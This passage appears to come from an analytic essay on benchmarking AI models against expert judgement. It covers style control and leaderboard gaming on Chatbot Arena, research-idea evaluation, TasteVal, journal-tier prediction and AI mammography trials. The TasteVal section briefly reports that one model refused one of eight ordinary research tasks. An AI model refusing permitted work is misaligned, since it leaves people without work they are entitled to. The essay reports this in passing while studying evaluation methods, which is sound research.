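The four features are answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The regression estimates the $\gamma$s and the models' strengths from the same votes, then ranks the models by strength alone.

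Length was by far the most important of the four features. With style control, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A similar correction had a smaller effect in MedArena, where ratings with and without it correlated at 0.96, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 50 points.

The correction cannot distinguish padding from useful explanation. Suppose that model A always explains its reasoning and model B does so half the time. Each wins half the votes when both explain, and A wins 73% when only A does, so A wins about 62% overall. The regression will attribute A's whole advantage to length and give the two models equal strength. That is correct if the explanations are padding, but wrong if they help readers to catch mistakes. The votes are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which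 is true.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, and they propose randomised trials to separate the effects.

The regression also misses any unlisted feature. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, because newer models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. Controlling for more features corrects more of the problem, but each added feature may also remove some real differences in quality.

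### Choosing models by their score

When a developer uses a score to choose between models, the effect of presentation increases. Suppose a laboratory has 27 variants of a model. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 5 rating points, and the appeal of their style varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. With enough votes to remove the noise, the best-scoring variant will be about 22 points above average. This gain divides in proportion to the two variances, 25 and 100, so about 4 points come from quality and 18 from style. A split like this is plausible because variants of one model tend to be similar in ability, and style is easy to change.

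In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 by citing the second place that an unreleased, experimental version had reached on Chatbot Arena. The site's operators said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). With style control, the experimental version fell to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Metas llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

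The two versions may also have differed in ability. But if the tuning for human preference accounts for most of the drop from 2nd to 32nd, style control removed only a small part of the tuning's effect. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of 101 models on the organisation's capability index at release, so it was not a weak model for its time.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. They argued that a company that can test many variants and publish only the best score will rank too high, even if the variants are equally good. To show this, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes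 on the leaderboard.

Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the confidence intervals of the two copies overlapped, that any company may test several variants, and that the bias is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison found an earlier reply disappointing because it did not address companies picking their best result.

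The disagreement about size comes mostly from differences in the number of votes. The best of 50 equally good variants scores on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard error of about 5. The identical copies had intervals of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. At that precision, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. Arena is right that new votes remove this kind of luck.

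However, new votes don't remove a preference for style. If a company chose its variant because voters liked the emojis, the next 2,000 voters will probably like them too. Arena argues that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, but that follows only if voters reward nothing except quality. Arena's own style control shows that they also reward length.

Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a model on the same amount of data, with different shares of it from the arena.

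| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 prompts from the site, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, but the MMLU score did not improve. Arena objected that an AI judge, not people, decides the wins on ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. The copies may also have become better at the kinds of questions visitors ask, which would be a real improvement that MMLU does not measure.

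A benchmark anchored to experts has the same weakness as Chatbot Arena, even though Chatbot Arena's voters are mostly not experts and its models write answers instead of judging them. A laboratory that keeps whichever AI judge agrees best with a panel, or trains one on the panel's labels, will tend to get a judge that shares the panel's taste in presentation, much like the third judge in the example.

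Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models using reward models based on millions of its users' votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. A reward model that predicts votes well will give presentation the same weight that voters give it on average, with much less noise. Arena could measure how much a new model has gained from presentation by rewriting the old and new models' answers in one plain style and asking people to vote again. If the new model kept its lead, length and formatting could not have been the main reason for it.

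## Checking expert consensus against outcomes

Putting every answer into one plain style removes one source of error from a panel's votes, but the votes are still opinions. Finding out which is wrong when a model and a panel disagree requires an outcome check, which compares both with evidence that neither produced.

When each item has two possible answers, an outcome check of the disagreements alone shows which side is more accurate. On items where the model and the panel agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these items add equally to the two accuracies. On the others, exactly one side is right. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the items and the model is right on a share $w$ of those, then

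$$\text{model's accuracy} - \text{panel's accuracy} = dw - d(1-w) = d(2w-1).$$

The two invented models, Leaner and Dissenter, each missed the same 30 of 100 pairs every time, so their scores were identical. If outcomes support the experts on all 30 of Leaner's misses but support Dissenter on all 30 of its own, Leaner is 30 points less accurate than the panel and Dissenter is 30 points more accurate.

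The formula needs outcomes that answer the question the experts were asked. Some of the available kinds of outcome depend much more on human opinion than others.

| Outcome | What it measures | Where opinion comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or later diagnosis | Whether the patient had the disease | Doctors choose whom to examine |
| Result of an experiment | Whether a method worked under the test's conditions | Someone chooses the conditions and the score |
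| Review of a finished project | How good experts think the work is | Throughout, though the reviewers know the results |
| Publication or award | Whether editors or a committee selected the work | Throughout |
| Citations | How often later papers refer to the work | Other researchers choose what to cite |

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts can rate the same research ideas very differently once somebody has carried them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one idea. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had written the other 24. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from them, without learning who had written it. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed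 the projects blind, rating them from 1 to 10. A similar group had earlier rated the same ideas as written proposals on the same scale.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

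The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. The human ideas' later lead is uncertain, because none of the four gaps is statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is much stronger, since their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

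Reviewers of the written proposals often had to assume that the method would work. One of them noted that an idea's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Six of the AI ideas also included studies with human raters that were too expensive to run, so the researchers replaced them with automatic evaluation. Leaving those six out does not change the result. Stricter reviewing is not a good explanation either, since the human ideas kept their scores on everything except the overall rating.

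The first ratings also did little to predict which ideas would do well within each group. The correlation between the overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, each figure has a margin of error of at least 0.4 either way, and noise in both sets of reviews pulls the correlations towards zero. The first reviewers may therefore have had some ability to predict the later ratings.

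An AI judge that preferred the human proposals from the start would have scored badly against the first panel, although the second panel's averages leaned toward the human proposals too. But the second panel's scores were also expert opinions. Its effectiveness rating comes closest to an outcome, because reviewers had to judge whether the method had beaten established alternatives. That rating still depends on how well people carried out the ideas, and they spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea.

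### Scoring research by its results

TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, doesn't use the panel for scoring. Its eight research tasks cover subjects such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate AI coder, the same one for every participant, runs the experiment on a single graphics processor and reports the result, and the model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

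The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert attempt used 40 processor hours to reach its final score and a model reached that score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same average. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

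These results seem hard to reconcile with TASTE, where most models did little better than guessing. For example, Claude Opus 5 matched 51% of TASTE's labels, but on four of TasteVal's tasks it was about level with the best expert attempts, with a multiplier of 1.12 (interval 0.64 to 1.85).

The two tests require different skills, though. In TASTE, a model gets one chance at each pair and loses the point if it chooses wrong. In TasteVal, it can try an idea, see it fail and try another, so a poor first guess wastes only some computing time. TasteVal also supplies the research problem, whereas a TASTE researcher could prefer a proposal because its problem seemed more important.

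TASTE's researchers also rewarded novelty, but TasteVal's participants could do well without much of it. An AI labeller examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. Most of the human experts' submissions also combined existing methods. A model could therefore be very good at improving a score and still misjudge which research question is worth a year's work, so its success on TasteVal would not show that TASTE's labels were wrong.

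TasteVal's tasks also have a quick, reliable score, which proposals for safety research often lack. When the researchers hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had known the rule.

Another part of the study tests something closer to judging proposals. Models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same run, and predicted each experiment's score. A simple baseline guessed that each score would equal the previous one, and random variation limited how accurate any prediction could be. The best model closed about half the gap between that baseline and that limit. A benchmark builder could ask experts for the same predictions. If the experts and a model disagreed about which of two experiments would score higher, the recorded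 scores would usually show which was right.

### Publication, awards and citations

Running experiments is expensive, while publication records already exist for millions of papers. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) turned 120 recent management papers into short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. People and models then guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each paper.

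| | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, average individual | 36.2% |
| The same 48, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four models trained on publication records | 55.0–59.2% |

The majority vote covers only the 89 pitches without a tie, and each pitch had about three expert ratings. The experts barely agreed on the tiers, with a kappa of 0.047.

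The answer key is itself a set of expert judgements, because editors and reviewers decided which papers their journals would publish. The results therefore don't show that the trained models judge research better than editors do. Those editors and reviewers had the whole paper, including methods and results, while the 48 experts had to guess the decision from a fragment. Where the authors chose to submit also affected the outcome. The trained models had learned from 4,479 other pitches which questions and framings tend to appear in which journals.

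Gong and colleagues call the journal tier a proxy for quality and warn that the trained models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work. Journals' standards also change. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 still got 46.7% right, but it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards.

Scoring by tier also exaggerates how far the frontier models were from the journals' judgement. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier, but this leniency wouldn't affect a ranking. When models had to choose between two pitches, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 77% of 300 pairs and GPT-5.2 on 79%. GPT-4.1 scored 76% before training on publication records and 84% after. Gong and colleagues gave this version of the test only to models, so we don't know whether the editors would have done better or worse.

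Model scores also agree with journal decisions in finance. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), papers that a model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years, a rise from 6.5% to about 9.4%. The model's scores evidently reflect some of the journals' standards, but the result does not show whether those standards pick out the best research.

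Citations raise the same problem, and so do awards, which are explicitly a committee's judgement. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models information from before a cut-off date and asked them about later events, such as which of four papers from the same conference would be cited most or which award tier a paper would reach. They call the design "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the citation count or the award, but neither directly measures the quality of an idea.

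Citations come from many more people, most of whom never met the panel, so they are more independent of it. But people also cite papers because the authors are famous or the topic is fashionable. The models in *Proof of Time* saw the authors' names, so a model could have done fairly well by recognising well-known researchers. The counts also came only months after the papers appeared. Ranking papers by citations per month rather than in total would remove older papers' head start, but would still favour a method that others can reuse within a week over a negative result that saves them a year. If a whole field believes something false, its citations will reflect that belief.

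Low scores on such tests don't necessarily reflect poor judgement of research, either. Ye and colleagues examined 1,759 runs in which models used tools to explore the evidence, and 504 ended because the model ran out of turns.

### Biopsies and later diagnoses

Medicine has outcomes that depend much less on opinion. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 15,356 women in Germany. Tissue samples confirmed 115 cancers. The AI alone had flagged ten of them, and it had missed 13 that a radiologist flagged. A benchmark anchored to the two radiologists would have marked the AI wrong on the ten cancers that only it had flagged.

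The tissue samples could settle only some of the disagreements, however, because a conference of radiologists decided which women needed further examination. A woman counted as free of cancer if the conference dismissed the suspicion or if nobody had flagged her. If both radiologists and the AI had missed a cancer, all three would have looked right.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this problem by using old mammograms from 45,602 women in London, with 39 months of follow-up. They replaced the second human reader with an AI system and had pairs of human readers make the final decision in cases that needed one. The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 before the next one and 52 at the next one.

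The pairs also had good reason to be sceptical. With their decisions, 96.8% of women without cancer would correctly not have been called back, up from 88.2%, which would have spared roughly 3,900 women a needless recall. Specialists had marked the location of the cancer in 84 of the AI's 93 correct warnings, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had pointed to the wrong place. In those 36 cases, the outcome supported the decision to recall the woman but not the AI's reading of the image.

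Because Warren and colleagues followed the whole group, they also found cancers that a review of disagreements would have missed. About two thirds of the 371 cancers diagnosed after the original screening had been flagged by neither the first human reader nor the AI. Some of these tumours were probably invisible or absent at screening, so not every failure to flag one was a mistake.

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when AI takes part, without anyone having to settle who read any particular image correctly. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes such a trial with 105,934 women. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed cancer in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with two human readers, a difference of about 11 women. The researchers mainly concluded that AI-supported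 screening was no worse. According to RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, screening caught 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the other, with similar rates of false alarms.

### A procedure for examining disagreements

A benchmark builder can use the same approach to find out what lies behind a model's low score.

1. Record the model's and the panel's answers and their reasons, and decide in advance which result would support which answer.
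2. Draw one random sample from the disagreements and another from the agreements. The most striking disagreements may be the most instructive, but they do not show how often each side is right.
3. Ask new experts to judge the sampled items, first without the reasons and then with them. Put all the reasons into one plain style and hide who gave them. For the agreements, have somebody write a case for the other answer, or the new experts will be able to tell that nobody chose it.
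4. Obtain outcomes for a random part of each sample.
5. Weight the results by how common agreements and disagreements are in the whole benchmark.

Hiding the source matters because people may dismiss an argument if they know it came from a machine. The readers in Warren and colleagues' study knew which marks were the AI's. They were dissatisfied with its assessment of 87% of the 93 cancers on which they overruled it, compared with 48% of all the cases they decided in the AI arm. The wrong locations explain some of this, but distrust of the AI may also have contributed.

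New experts can catch misreadings and careless mistakes, but they may share the first panel's misconceptions. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial in which reviewers examined 26,505 X-ray reports on which an AI system and a radiologist disagreed, and the radiology review served as the standard of truth. If radiologists in general overlook a certain kind of shadow, such a review will tend to count the AI's correct warnings about it as false alarms.

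Outcomes for even a few items show how far to trust the new experts on the rest. Suppose the experts judge 100 disagreements and the builder can get outcomes for 30 of them. If the outcomes support the experts on 27 of the 30, their verdicts on the other 70 are good evidence, but if the outcomes support them on only 18, those verdicts are probably little better than chance.

The next example shows why the agreements need checking too. A model and a panel agree on 750 of 1,000 pairs, and the builder obtains outcomes for 100 of the agreements and 100 of the disagreements.

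| | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs checked | Model right | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 250 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Agreements | 750 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

The model's estimated accuracy is $0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 77.5\%$, and the panel's is 82.5%. The 5-point gap has a 95% interval from about 0 to 10, so checking 100 disagreements is barely enough to show that the panel is more accurate. If the builder had checked only the disagreements and assumed the agreements were right, the gap would have been the same, but the panel's accuracy would have appeared to be 90%. The model also made about 75 of the panel's estimated 175 mistakes.

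### Where outcomes are late, costly or missing

Even 30 outcomes would be expensive to obtain for many research proposals. Si and colleagues paid each researcher $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which came to about $2,700 per idea before computing and review costs. At that rate, carrying out both proposals in 30 disputed pairs would cost about $160,000. AI agents could make this much cheaper for experiments they can run themselves, as the cost of a TasteVal run suggests. The builder would still have to check that the agents had carried out both proposals in each pair equally well.

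Some outcomes also take years to confirm. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined mammograms that an AI system had rated as high-risk and two radiologists had read as normal. The researchers counted a woman as cancer-free only after two more clear screenings, with up to six years of follow-up. A laboratory that waited that long to check a model would have replaced it many times by then. Using old cases with known outcomes avoids the wait, but a language model's training data may include those outcomes.

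People's judgements can also influence the outcomes meant to test them. If a laboratory funds the proposals its panel prefers and gives them its best staff, that support will probably improve their results. The proposals it rejects will produce no results, so the laboratory can't learn whether a model was right to prefer them. Si and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assigning ideas at random. A laboratory could similarly reserve a small part of its budget for proposals chosen at random from those on which the model and the panel disagree.

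One result seldom settles a disagreement. A proposal with a 20% chance of a major discovery may be a better bet than one that will almost certainly produce a minor improvement, but it will look like the worse choice four times out of five. The benchmark's builder needs results from many proposals and a way to give rare large successes their proper weight.

Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements among TASTE's researchers, but not those that came from the different weights they gave to importance, tractability and novelty. Two researchers could agree on every likely result of a proposal and still disagree about whether it was worth funding. An experiment also could not have settled the LMCA raters' lasting disagreement about how compelling a thought experiment was. If a model departs from a clear consensus on a question like this, no experiment will show which side is right,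 but the builder can check the model's reasoning for contradictions and see whether experts change their minds when they read it.
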